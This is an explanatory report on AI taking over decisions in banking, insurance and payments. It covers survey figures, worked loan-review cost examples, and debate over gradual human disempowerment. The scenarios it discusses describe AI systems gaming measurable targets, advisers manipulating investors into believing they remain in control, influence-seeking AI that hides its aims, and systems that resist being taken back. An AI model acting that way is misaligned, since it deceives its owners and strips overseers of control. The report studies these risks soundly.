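# AI in charge of financial systems: economic and institutional consequences, and how to assess them in advance

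## What the financial system does and how much of it AI already runs

A financial system is the set of banks, insurers, investment funds, markets and payment networks through which people and companies save, borrow, pay and protect themselves against losses. Computers have done part of this work since the 1950s. In the past few years, financial firms have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that recommend decisions and, in some cases, carry them out. Delegation means giving a system the authority to make or carry out a decision that a person used to make. Many small delegations, spread over years and thousands of institutions, could change who controls credit, savings and public money. They could also do little more than make loans and payments cheaper while the same people stay in charge. Judging which outcome is more likely requires knowing what finance does and how much of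 it people have already delegated.

### The four functions

*Intelligent financial system* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024), a working paper of the Bank for International Settlements, examines four functions of finance. Intermediation brings savers and borrowers together. A bank, for example, takes deposits that customers can withdraw at short notice, lends the money for years, and has to judge who will repay. Insurers collect premiums from many people to compensate the few who suffer a fire, an illness or an accident, so they have to estimate how likely each loss is. Asset managers choose shares, bonds and other investments for pension savers and other clients. Payment systems move money from buyer to seller, record who has paid, and try to stop fraud.

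All of this work processes information, and much of it produces a price, such as an interest rate, an insurance premium or a share price. Aldasoro and colleagues compare the financial system with a brain, because it gathers scattered information into prices that coordinate the rest of the economy. The comparison is loose, but a single loan shows the mechanism behind it.

Suppose a bakery asks its bank for £40,000 for one year to buy an oven. The bank pays an interest rate c for the money it lends. It puts the probability that the bakery will default at p, and in that case it expects to lose a share L of the loan and all of the interest. Leaving out staff costs and profit, the bank breaks even at the interest rate

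r = (c + pL) / (1 − p).

If c is 4%, L is 60% and p is 4%, the rate is about 6.7%, or about £2,670 in interest. If p is 8%, the rate rises to about 9.6%, or about £3,830. An oven that adds £3,000 to the bakery's profit before interest is worth buying at the lower rate but not at the higher one, so the purchase depends on the bank's estimate of p. Across all the mortgages and company loans in a country, such estimates help determine which houses and factories get built. An insurer's estimate of flood risk similarly affects where people can afford to live. Whoever or whatever produces these estimates, or acts on them, therefore has influence well outside the financial sector.

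### Rules, predictions and actions

Automation in finance has come in generations that differ in what people can delegate to them. The oldest follows rules that a programmer writes, such as refusing a loan if the applicant has traded for less than two years. Banks adopted computers early, and Aldasoro and colleagues say the IBM 650 of 1954 became popular partly because it made finance more efficient. Rule-based programs later automated risk analysis, fraud detection and some trading, and made new products such as index funds possible. People could usually see why these programs reached their results, but the programs were rigid and needed a lot of supervision.

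Machine learning replaces the handwritten rule with a pattern extracted from past data. A lender feeds in the records of many earlier loans and gets back a model that estimates p for the next applicant. The estimate can draw on far more signals than a rule could hold, including news and social media. But Aldasoro and colleagues point out that these models adapt to new data, often without human intervention, and their workings become hard to follow. The model only makes the prediction, so a person or another piece of software still has to decide whether to approve the loan given the 4% estimate.

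AI agents close that gap. They are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions, such as payments or trades, with limited human direction. The newest agents build on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues and can therefore write, summarise and program. Developers add planning, long-term memory and access to outside tools, for instance to run code, use the internet or place a trade. In June 2024 Aldasoro and colleagues still described these agents as the next frontier, with prototypes mainly in programming. By October 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how UK financial firms treat customers and markets, noted that agents can already search across products, manage payments and investments, and transact with other agents, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*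 (2026).

We cannot judge how much authority a system has by how sophisticated it is. A simple program can block a card payment with no person involved, while an advanced agent may only draft a memo for a credit committee. Autonomous programs that use no language model have long traded in some markets, most notably in high-frequency trading.

### A ladder of delegation

Authority needs its own scale. The FCA's adviser-led study of AI in retail finance, published in July 2026, uses a five-level spectrum of autonomy, according to the law firm Skadden's podcast *The Mills Review*. A simple scale for a single decision can also have five levels. The table shows the bakery's application at each level, with invented numbers.

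| Rung | What the system does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Gathers the bakery's accounts and estimates a 4% chance of default | Decides whether to lend, and at what rate |
| Recommend | Proposes a loan at 7%, with reasons | Accepts, changes or rejects the proposal and makes the offer |
| Act after human approval | Prepares the contract and the payment, then waits | A named loan officer accepts before anything takes effect |
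| Act within limits | Approves the loan and pays it out, because the sum is under £50,000 and the estimated risk under 5% | Sets the limits, handles cases outside them and checks samples afterwards |
| Act freely | Chooses borrowers, prices and lending criteria in pursuit of a profit target | Sets the target and looks at the results |

Human approval in the strict sense, the middle rung of the ladder, means that a named person must accept a proposed action before it takes effect. The next step up is the largest, because a person stops deciding on the bakery's loan and instead decides on a class of loans that includes it, and may never hear of the bakery. Some firms already feel pressure to take that step. The Bank of England held three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025, and its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that the rise of agents challenged the idea of keeping a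 "human-in-the-loop". Several participants wanted risk management to put more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes, which is roughly how supervision works on the fourth rung.

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision, correct it and bear the consequences. Delegating a decision does not by itself transfer that duty. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that four UK regulators, including the FCA, declared on 30 October 2026 that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. The bank is therefore as accountable for the bakery's loan on the top rung as on the bottom one. But its ability to fulfil that duty can weaken on higher rungs, because nobody at the bank may know why the system refused the loan.

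### How far firms have gone

The most detailed recent figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, a survey that the Bank of England ran jointly with the FCA and published on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies that responded, 86% reported using AI. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions on agents, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year.

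Most of those agents sit low on the ladder. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown for the 105 firms:

- 80% used agents to support decisions.
- 46% had systems that could carry out actions within predefined rules.
- 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, which need human approval for certain actions.
- 2% had agents with broad autonomy, able to start and complete actions with limited human involvement at the time.

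The shares add up to more than 100% because one firm can have several kinds of agent. The 22% could belong on the third or fourth rung of the ladder, because an agent that needs approval for certain actions may be free to take all other actions without it. The 2%, which is two firms, is easier to place and belongs near the top.

The work agents do matters as much as how freely they can act. Agents for office productivity and programming were the most common. Some 16% of firms used agents for automated communication with customers, and 34% did so or planned to. For executing trades, initiating payments and approving customer outcomes, the share was no higher than 9%, even including plans for the coming year. An agent that acts within predefined rules is therefore much more likely to be doing a task like sorting IT tickets than lending to businesses.

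These percentages count firms, which vary widely in size. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that the ten largest respondents held 43% of all the AI systems in the survey and 62% of the high-materiality ones, meaning those that firms themselves rated as mattering most. If two firms have broadly autonomous agents, the consequences depend heavily on whether they are two of the country's biggest banks or two small brokers.

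Outside suppliers provided 39% of all reported systems but 53% of the highly material ones, up from 35% two years earlier. According to Lewis Silkin, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding to oversee systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% did so for systems from outside. Otherwise, they relied mostly on suppliers' assurances and contracts to oversee outside systems. A bank that relies on these can still compensate a customer for a wrong decision, but it will have more trouble explaining the decision.

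### What the figures can and cannot be compared with

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put the share of firms using AI at 75%, up from 58% in 2022. These figures and the 2026 figure don't reliably measure growth across the sector. Legal 500 cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between 2024 and 2026, and that the results describe only the firms that took part. If more large banks answer in one year than in another, the average rises even if no firm has changed what it does. The apparent jump in generative AI, which produces text, images or code, also rests on two different measures. Generative AI made up 56% of reported AI *systems* in 2026, while the 17% usually set beside it is the share of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind such tools, among reported *use cases* in 2024. Growth on that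 scale is plausible, but its exact size is unknown.

Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on which firms are surveyed. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a survey of early 2025 in which 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, while the Bank and the FCA had found roughly 75% among financial firms a few months before. Across the whole economy, adoption was also more than twice as high among larger firms as among smaller ones, so a sample with many small companies will give a much lower figure. The share of firms with agents in the 2026 survey also depends on which firms are counted. If none of the 91 firms that answered only part of the questionnaire had agents, the share among all 196 respondents would be about 43% rather than 80%.

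The research arm of Hong Kong's Academy of Finance commissioned a survey and interviews between January and July 2026. HK01's Chinese-language news report *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%* says that 13% of financial institutions had adopted AI agents and another 56% planned to. Firms that prioritised agents meant to use them for internal, procedure-heavy work such as back-office operations, customer identity checks and anti-money-laundering controls. The gap between Hong Kong's 13% and the UK's 80% is too large to reflect only a difference between the two financial centres. The UK figure includes coding assistants and agents that only support decisions, while the Hong Kong respondents may well have had more independent systems in mind. They also answered earlier in the year. The two surveys agree more closely on the kind of work involved, most of which customers don't see.

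Banks expect AI to do far more than it does now. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 76% of 300 banking leaders polled in 31 countries expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. SAS and Microsoft took part in the research and sell the tools for this, which is a reason for some caution about the figure. Still, the respondents have budgets, and their expectations can influence what gets built. The FCA's *The Mills Review* (July 2026) also describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, but says nobody knows how far this will go.

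"AI running finance" thus describes a possible future, though some functions are already close to it. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, automated systems do best where feedback is fast and the relevant data are digital and plentiful. A trading program gets feedback within seconds on whether a trade made money and can make thousands more the same day, while a bank that lends to a bakery for ten years may wait most of that time to find out whether it judged well. By that reasoning, long-term capital allocation should be among the last functions to move up the ladder, although better models could change the order.

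Structural changes would matter most. These are lasting changes in who decides, who depends on whom and which rules bind, unlike temporary shocks such as a market crash from which prices recover. In her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden agreed that AI has broad and probably long-term implications for how finance serves the rest of the economy. For example, a bank that lets a system approve small loans but keeps its loan officers can give those decisions back to them next month. If the bank has let the officers go and only a supplier's staff understand the system, taking the decisions back could require years of hiring and training.

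## Scenarios of a gradual handover and the incentives behind them

A bank that can no longer take its lending decisions back from AI has lost some control over them. Several writers have asked what would happen if the same thing occurred across the whole economy. They fear what is now called gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over institutions as AI replaces people in many small steps, without any sudden seizure of control. Their scenarios are speculative and rest mostly on argument. They concern finance directly because they involve companies, investors and banks, and because some of the incentives behind them already exist.

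### Companies that trade mainly with each other

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, described an early scenario of gradual handover in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in technology, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program that runs the business better. Each replacement raises profits. Later an algorithm-run investment fund owns the company, which now makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials. Algorithm-run banks lend to it and to its customers. Mines, roads and factories multiply and the growth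 figures look healthy, but hardly any of this activity serves people.

Alexander himself raises the objection that the chain of ownership should always end with human shareholders, because the first companies had to sell to people, later ones sold to those companies, and somebody had to make the first investment. He thinks it could still go wrong by accident. One company might turn steel into mining robots while another uses mining robots to produce steel, and the two could keep trading even if nobody else wanted either product. Or a hundred layers of companies might separate a mine from the people it ultimately serves, each slightly out of line with the next. If every layer preserved 99% of the goals of the layer above, and the losses compounded, only about 37% would survive a hundred layers.

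The 99% figure is invented, and real companies correct this kind of drift when customers leave or owners complain. Alexander's scenario therefore requires that these corrections stop working as the chain grows. He did not expect this future, because he thought far more capable AI would probably disrupt the world before such an economy could form.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) tells several versions of a story about a "production web", in which competition drives automation. It begins with software that studies a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let it direct their staff. Companies that hold back lose ground, so the software spreads. The most automated firms, in sectors such as construction and utilities, close deals fastest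 with one another and eventually can meet all their own needs. Their workers leave with generous retirement packages, and everyone can buy goods at very low prices.

In one version, banks struggle to keep up with the flow of transactions. Some automate too, and the firms in the web move their accounts to them. Governments demand detailed reports on what the firms spend and how society benefits. But some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom, so stricter countries either follow or lose importance. Boards of directors still exist but cannot tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. Courts offer little help, because cheap goods make harm to consumers hard to prove. By the time people want to shut the web down, they depend on it for their basic needs. The story ends with human extinction, after the machines use up or destroy farmland,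 drinking water and oxygen.

In another version, the firms abandon the banks and use digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Critch changes such details to show that the outcome does not depend on which institution automates first. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. One person can wander off and someone else can take the lead, but the group still arrives. By the same reasoning, fixing a single company or AI system would not prevent the outcome as long as competitive pressure continued.

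Critch's argument depends on that pressure, but the pressure alone is not enough to support it. If an automated firm faithfully serves its shareholders, they receive its profits and can spend them on protecting farmland and clean water. The companies in Critch's scenario have opaque objectives left over from training on productive business practices. The scenario works only if those objectives differ from what the owners want and the owners fail to notice in time.

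### Owners who misjudge what they own

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains how owners could fail to notice the handover. He distinguishes goals that are easy to measure over short periods, such as an investor's wealth on paper, from goals that are much harder to measure, such as the investor's effective control over resources. Machine learning helps with both, but far more with the easily measured kind, because a system can try huge numbers of strategies and keep whichever raises the score.

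A bank might reward its lending system for loans that borrowers repay on time in the first year. The system might then raise its score by offering struggling borrowers a second loan to cover payments on the first. If the bank forbids this, the system may find another way to raise its score, and the bank may write another rule. Christiano expects such fixes to work for a while. As the economy grows more complex, people would need AI to design the fixes too, and that AI would also optimize for something easy to measure.

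In Christiano's scenario, investors still own shares in increasingly profitable companies. When they try to use their profits to change the world, advisers manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded. Most people notice rising wealth and vaguely sense that something is wrong. Christiano thinks there may be no clear moment when people recognize the problem, because the changes resemble corporate lobbying or familiar conflicts between managers and owners. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

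He adds a more abrupt ending. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence and behave well as long as doing so gains them more influence. A war or a serious cyberattack could then set off failures in many automated systems at once, or military forces might ignore an order from their leaders. This ending requires AI systems with hidden aims, whereas the slow decline requires only that systems exploit the available measures faster than people can improve them.

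### How losses could spread from the economy to the state

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, turn such stories into a general argument with six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them in line through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
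3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harm to people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Losses spread, since money can buy political influence and political influence can bring in more money.
6. If many systems drift at once, people could lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and in the end even to support themselves.

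The argument depends mainly on the idea that institutions treat people tolerably well because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and that the share of output paid to workers has stayed near 60% for over a century. A bank that mistreats its customers loses deposits, and one that mistreats its staff loses the people who make its loans. If AI did most of the work, wages would no longer give most people money to spend, and strikes would have little effect. Governments might also depend less on their citizens' taxes.

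The steady labour share can also count against this argument, because it shows that people kept finding paid work through a century of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, whereas AI could also take over the more complex work that people moved into. Their reply depends on a forecast of what AI will be able to do, which the historical record cannot settle.

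Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth and may grow richer, but their share of economic influence shrinks as AI systems make more of the decisions. They might live on shares they own or on payments from the state, and growth figures would look excellent. Even wages could be misleading, because in a simplified trajectory plotted by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that still looks rich, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Households would probably notice this first in the price of necessities.

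Evidence for relative disempowerment would not by itself show that absolute disempowerment follows, and personal judgements of the danger differ widely. Christiano wrote in the comments on *What failure looks like* that, in his median outcome, people solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, wrote in 2024 that he saw a 50% chance of humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that leads to extinction.

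### When a firm stops reviewing

The slow scenarios all begin with ordinary business decisions. A loan officer takes years to train, while a bank can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and run it day and night. Kulveit and colleagues add that employers face wage rules, payroll contributions and safety standards for human workers, and few equivalent costs for AI. This difference is smaller in finance, where UK regulators hold a firm responsible whether a person or an AI agent acts. Even when the system does most of the work, the firm still has to pay people to check it.

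A profit-seeking firm will keep human review as long as review costs less than the losses it prevents. Let w be the cost of the reviewer's time per decision and d the cost of the delay. Let e be the probability that the system's proposal is badly wrong, k the share of bad proposals that the reviewer catches, and H the loss from each one that gets through. Review pays for itself if

w + d < e × k × H.

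Suppose the bakery's bank has an AI system that prepares all its small-business loans (the numbers are again invented). A loan officer spends half an hour reviewing each one, which costs £30. The review takes a day, and 1% of applicants go elsewhere because of the delay. Each lost loan would have earned the bank £1,000, so the delay costs £10 per application. One proposal in a hundred is badly wrong, the officer catches half of these, and each one that gets through costs the bank £12,000. Review therefore costs £40 per application and prevents an expected loss of £60.

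Then a rival drops human review and starts answering within a minute. Now 10% of the bank's applicants leave rather than wait a day, which raises the cost of delay to £100. Review costs £130 and still prevents only £60 of losses, though neither the AI system nor the loan officer has become worse. The table adds two more cases.

| Situation | Cost of review per application | Expected loss it prevents | Cheaper for the bank |
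|---|---|---|---|
| No fast rival | £30 + £10 = £40 | £60 | Keep review |
| Rival answers in a minute | £30 + £100 = £130 | £60 | Drop review |
| No fast rival, and the system makes half as many errors | £30 + £10 = £40 | £30 | Drop review |
| Fast rival, and the bank must also pay for £20,000 of harm to others per error | £30 + £100 = £130 | £160 | Keep review |

Dropping review can be harmless. If the system makes half as many errors, 0.5% of loans are bad without review, the same share that got past the loan officer before. The bank saves money and the bakery gets its answer sooner. When the fast rival forces the bank to drop review, however, the share of bad loans doubles from 0.5% to 1%. The harm to others in the last row could include a supplier whose bill goes unpaid after a borrower fails. A bank that doesn't have to pay for such harm will leave it out of its calculation.

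Competition can also make both banks worse off. The rival gains by automating first, because it attracts impatient borrowers. Once both banks answer within a minute, neither wins customers from the other. Each has saved £40 per application but taken on £60 of extra losses, so each is £20 per application worse off than when both kept their loan officers. Neither wants to be the only one to bring back human review, because it would lose impatient borrowers to the other.

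The bank's incentive to keep human review also depends on how good the review is. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, asks what human oversight is worth if the overseers don't understand what is happening, know that they cannot decide better than the AI, and expect to lose their jobs if they slow it down. In the example, loan officers in that position might catch only a fifth of bad proposals instead of half. Review would then prevent £24 of losses, and the bank would save money by dropping it even without a fast rival, although training the reviewers better might be wiser.

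### Why delegation is hard to reverse

Suppose the rival later closes and the cost of delay falls back to £10. Review would again save the bank £20 per application. But if the bank has dismissed its loan officers, it must recruit and train a new team for, say, £600,000. With 10,000 applications a year, review saves £200,000 annually, so recovering that cost would take three years. A manager who expects another fast competitor within that time will leave the system in charge, even though the reason for dropping review has gone.

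Skills can start to disappear before any system takes over. When people expect AI to do a task soon, firms spend less on training for it and workers choose other careers, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. The resulting shortage of competent people makes automation more likely and more necessary. They do not measure the effect, but it could plausibly occur in a credit department, where junior officers learn from hundreds of routine applications. If a system handles all of these and passes on only the difficult ones, the officers who receive them will eventually be people who never had that training.

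A bank can slow the loss by having a small team decide a random sample of applications without the system's help. The sample would also show how often the system goes wrong. But the team costs money every year and proves its value mainly in an emergency, so it is an obvious thing to cut when a rival offers cheaper loans.

In an interview on the AXRP podcast (2021), Christiano described a far larger version of the problem, comparing mass delegation to AI with hiring 100 billion employees who together are much more powerful than humanity. In his scenario, people would have no other way to get the work done, the system could stop them from taking it back, and nearly everyone doing anything in the world would oppose the change. Only the lack of an alternative has a close parallel at the bakery's bank today. AI systems that defend their own position are still speculative, but people could resist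 the change without any new technology. Borrowers used to an answer within a minute will object to waiting a day, and the system's supplier will object to losing the contract.

### Whether control stays with people

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a very different future. In what they consider the median outcome, described in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), people and organisations keep most of the control, and people spend more and more of their working time controlling AI. In slides for the World Bank with the same title, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. If he and Kapoor are right, the bakery's loan officer will spend less time on single loans and more on setting limits, testing the system and investigating its mistakes. Such a slow change would also give regulators time to write new rules and banks time to train people for the new work.

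*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the online forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but calls it a non sequitur to conclude from this that "AI is normal technology". The reply is right about the logic. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a change that comes in small steps, so a slow pace is compatible with both views. The views differ on whether the people whose job is to control AI will be able to refuse what it proposes. A loan officer who accepts 400 proposals a day to clear the queue would count as working in "AI control", as would one who tests the system and can suspend it, but the first has very little control.

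Critics also doubt that institutions would give way as easily as some of the scenarios suggest. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) objects to treating artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, as a solvent for human institutions. The criticism fits Alexander's final stage well, because central banks and tax offices play no part in that stage. It applies less to Critch's version with automated banks, where regulators do respond and fail only because countries compete for business.

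The two camps are closer on practical measures than their titles suggest. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor set out the drawbacks of extraordinary government measures, such as restrictions on what AI companies may release, and favour resilience instead. They also examine why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. For a bank, resilience would plausibly include trained staff who can take over when the AI system fails, and having them would also make delegation reversible.

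### What legal ownership is worth

The economist Tyler Cowen objected to Kulveit and colleagues that people could still own the companies and elect the governments even if AI systems make most decisions. He expects widespread human ownership and lasting checks and balances, and he sees no reason why AI systems in different countries would collude against people. He also asks when humans were ever in control. Mowshowitz quotes and answers him.

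Mowshowitz replies that the argument requires no collusion. He adds a premise, which Kulveit and colleagues leave unstated, that owners will increasingly let AI systems act on their own because owners who insist on deciding will lose to those who don't. Owners who delegate this way keep legal title and the dividends but no longer make the decisions. Shareholders of large companies are already in a similar position, but they can protect themselves by replacing the managers. This works only as long as they can tell good managers from bad ones, which Christiano's misled investors can no longer do.

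Ownership may also lose value as the economy changes. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital is not enough to keep power in periods of rapid growth. The example is England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. But losing power to a new class is much less severe than being unable to meet basic needs, so the example supports relative disempowerment much better than absolute disempowerment.

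Owners' share of capital might shrink only slowly. Suppose people own half of all capital, automated funds outside anyone's effective control own the other half, and both earn the same return. The funds reinvest everything they earn, while people spend a tenth of their returns and reinvest the rest. By the time the funds' capital has grown 100-fold, people's capital has grown about 63-fold, and their share has fallen from 50% to 39%. People are then much richer but have less influence relative to the funds. A fast or ruinous loss would require other causes, such as much lower returns for people, fraud, or a state that no longer enforces their property rights.

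Voters could demand such enforcement, along with rules for AI. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies can use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for several decades. But many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned smoking in public places, so tobacco is better evidence that companies can cause long, harmful delays than that they can block regulation permanently. The defenders' case is strongest where the delay itself does lasting damage, for instance because the people who could have taken the work back have retired.

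### Whether AI advisers would warn people

AI systems that do what their users want could tell people that they are losing control. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, made a similar objection in the comments on Christiano's post. He considers the in-between scenarios unstable. In his view, people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and reverse most of the manipulation, while people who had lost that ability would soon lose nearly everything else. Christiano had conceded earlier in the exchange that the slow phase could look brief to an onlooker, though he thought it was the last period in which people could still change the outcome.

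Mowshowitz agrees that asking a well-aligned AI how to prevent gradual disempowerment could work, but he would not want it as the main plan because people might take irreversible steps first, such as making very capable AI available to everyone.

The two banks show another limit. An honest adviser to the bakery's bank would report that human review costs £130 per application but prevents only £60 of losses, so the bank should drop it. The adviser could correctly add that all banks would be better off if they all kept review, but no bank could profitably do so alone.

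If a rule required every bank to take a day to review a loan, impatient applicants would have no faster lender to turn to, the cost of delay would fall back to about £10, and review would pay for itself again. A national rule could probably hold for bakeries, which tend to borrow close to home. It would be much harder to maintain for trading firms that can move their business to another country, and Critch's scenario depends on this weakness. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the incentive to evade a rule grows with the value lost by following it.

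### Bounded autonomy

Banks also have options between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, considers "bounded autonomy" the most plausible outcome in the near term. AI agents would work as supervised assistants, monitoring systems and tools that act within set constraints, all inside decision processes that people run. The forecast fits the UK survey, in which agents that support decisions or follow predefined rules were common and broadly autonomous ones were very rare. However, Gong's paper is mainly conceptual and doesn't test the forecast. Its empirical part is an exploratory study of how share prices respond to announcements about AI agents.

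The review calculation suggests why firms might settle there. Suppose the bank can identify the riskiest tenth of applications, and the system errs on 5.5% of those and 0.5% of the rest. The average error rate is still 1%. With the fast rival in business, reviewing a risky application costs £130 and prevents £330 of losses, but reviewing any other prevents only £30. The bank therefore does best by sending only the riskiest tenth to a loan officer. About 0.7% of its loans are then bad, compared with 0.5% under full review and 1% with no review. Most borrowers get an answer within a minute, and some loan officers keep their jobs and skills.

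This compromise depends on knowing where the system is likely to be wrong. If it is confident but wrong about a new kind of business, nobody checks the application. The boundary between reviewed and unreviewed applications can also move. In the example, review is worthwhile only when the chance of error exceeds (w + d) / (k × H), which is about 0.7% without the fast rival and 2.2% with it. A still faster market would raise the threshold further, and every year without a serious loss would give the bank a reason to let the system approve larger loans. Gong's forecast covers only the near term and leaves open how much a loan officer would still decide after ten such adjustments.

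## Cheaper finance: the size of the gains and who receives them

The bakery's bank counted all the money it saved on loan review as its own gain. But the case for AI in finance rests largely on the hope that such savings will reach the people who borrow, save and buy insurance. How much they gain depends on what they pay for finance now and how prices change once banks' costs fall.

### Where the savings could come from

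A small loan takes about as much work to check as a large one. If a loan officer's time costs £600 per application, that is 1.5% of the bakery's £40,000 loan but 15% of a £4,000 loan to a market trader. The bank would probably turn the trader away, however likely she is to repay. If AI cuts the cost to £60, it falls to 1.5% of her loan. Aldasoro and colleagues say that machine learning can make underwriting (deciding whether to lend and on what terms) cheaper and open credit to people whom lenders used to exclude. They add that few institutions had taken full advantage of this by 2024.

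AI can also use evidence that older methods ignored. *On Fintech and Financial Inclusion* (Philippon, 2019) cites a study of a German online retailer in which the data customers left by visiting the website predicted default at least as well as credit bureau scores.

Part of the saving in fraud detection comes from fewer false alarms. Suppose a bank's system flags 10,000 payments a month, of which 800 are fraudulent, and each check costs £5. A better system that catches the same 800 with only 4,000 flags saves £30,000 a month and annoys far fewer customers. Back-office work such as identity checks, insurance claims and reports to regulators offers similar savings. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in *AI and Central Banking* (2025) that financial firms had so far adopted AI mostly for this kind of efficiency, such as classifying text and searching for information inside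 the firm. He warned that productivity might fall at first, because firms have to spend heavily on reorganising their work before it pays off.

Some of a firm's gains come at its rivals' expense. A bank with a better model avoids borrowers who will default, and some of them then borrow from its competitors. A faster trading program takes profits from slower ones. Aldasoro and colleagues list such "zero-sum arms races" among the drawbacks of automated trading. The financial sector can therefore spend a lot on technology without becoming cheaper for its users.

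### The unit cost of intermediation

The unit cost of intermediation measures how expensive finance is as a whole. It is the yearly income of the financial sector divided by the assets it intermediates:

unit cost = (wages + profits in finance) / (household credit + company debt and shares + liquid assets such as deposits).

Philippon calculates that creating and maintaining a dollar of financial assets in the United States cost about two cents a year from 1886 to 2015. In other words, savers earned about two percentage points less than borrowers paid. The cost stayed around this level even as the telephone, the computer and the internet spread. *Has the US Finance Industry Become Less Efficient?* (Philippon, 2015) puts the range at 1.5–2% and finds that the cost per dollar does not fall as the volume grows. Philippon's *Finance productivity and distribution* cites similar figures for Germany,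 Britain and France.

One possible explanation is that more poor households and start-ups have gained access to credit, and lending to them costs more per dollar than lending to large companies. When Philippon adjusts for this, the unit cost is lower throughout but still shows no significant decline over time. He wrote in 2019 that the unit cost had begun to fall in the previous five years, but the series he plotted ends in 2015, too early to show any effect of generative AI.

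In a country with a yearly output of £1,000 billion and intermediated assets of £4,000 billion, a fall in the unit cost from 2% to 1.5% would reduce the financial sector's yearly income from £80 billion to £60 billion. The £20 billion difference is 2% of the country's output. On the bakery's loan, the cost of intermediation would drop from £800 a year to £600. The bakery could receive the £200 as lower interest, the savers who funded the loan could receive it as higher interest, or they could share it.

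The £20 billion is also income that bank employees and shareholders no longer receive. To earn £80 billion again, the sector would have to intermediate a third more assets.

The unit cost can also be misleading. If a bank replaces staff with cheap software and keeps its prices the same, its profits rise by as much as its wages fall, so the unit cost stays at 2% even if the savings are large. If the bank instead spends the former wages on AI from an outside supplier, that money no longer counts towards the sector's income, because it is not part of the bank's wages or profits. The unit cost then falls even though customers pay as much as before. This could become a real problem, since outside suppliers already provide more than half of the most important AI systems in UK finance.

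### How competition divides the saving

Suppose two banks each spend £800 a year on running a loan like the bakery's, and charge the bakery exactly that amount on top of the cost of funds and expected defaults. Automation cuts that £800 cost to £600. Who gets the £200 saving depends on what the other bank does and how easily the bakery can switch banks.

| Situation | The bakery pays | The bakery gains | The bank gains |
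|---|---|---|---|
| Only one bank automates | Just under £800 | Almost nothing | Almost £200 |
| Both automate, and switching banks is free | £600 | £200 | Nothing |
| Both automate, and switching costs the bakery the equivalent of £150 a year | £750 | £50 | £150 |

In the last case, the banks may spend much of their £150 on attracting new customers. *FinTech and Customer Capital* (He, Mostrom and Sufi, 2026) finds that financial technology firms invest significantly more in winning and keeping customers than traditional financial firms. The paper explores possible reasons, including the need to build trust and a heavier reliance on customer data. This spending is valuable to the firm, but it can absorb savings that would otherwise lower prices. If pricing systems learn to stop competing, the bakery could receive none of the £200.

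The older evidence on mortgages suggests that customers benefited more from faster service than from lower prices. Philippon cites research in which online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more, although their borrowers were more creditworthy than those of other non-bank lenders. That is about £300 a year on a £200,000 mortgage. Another study he cites found that technology-based lenders processed applications 20% faster without taking on more risk. Some borrowers may have been willing to pay more for the convenience.

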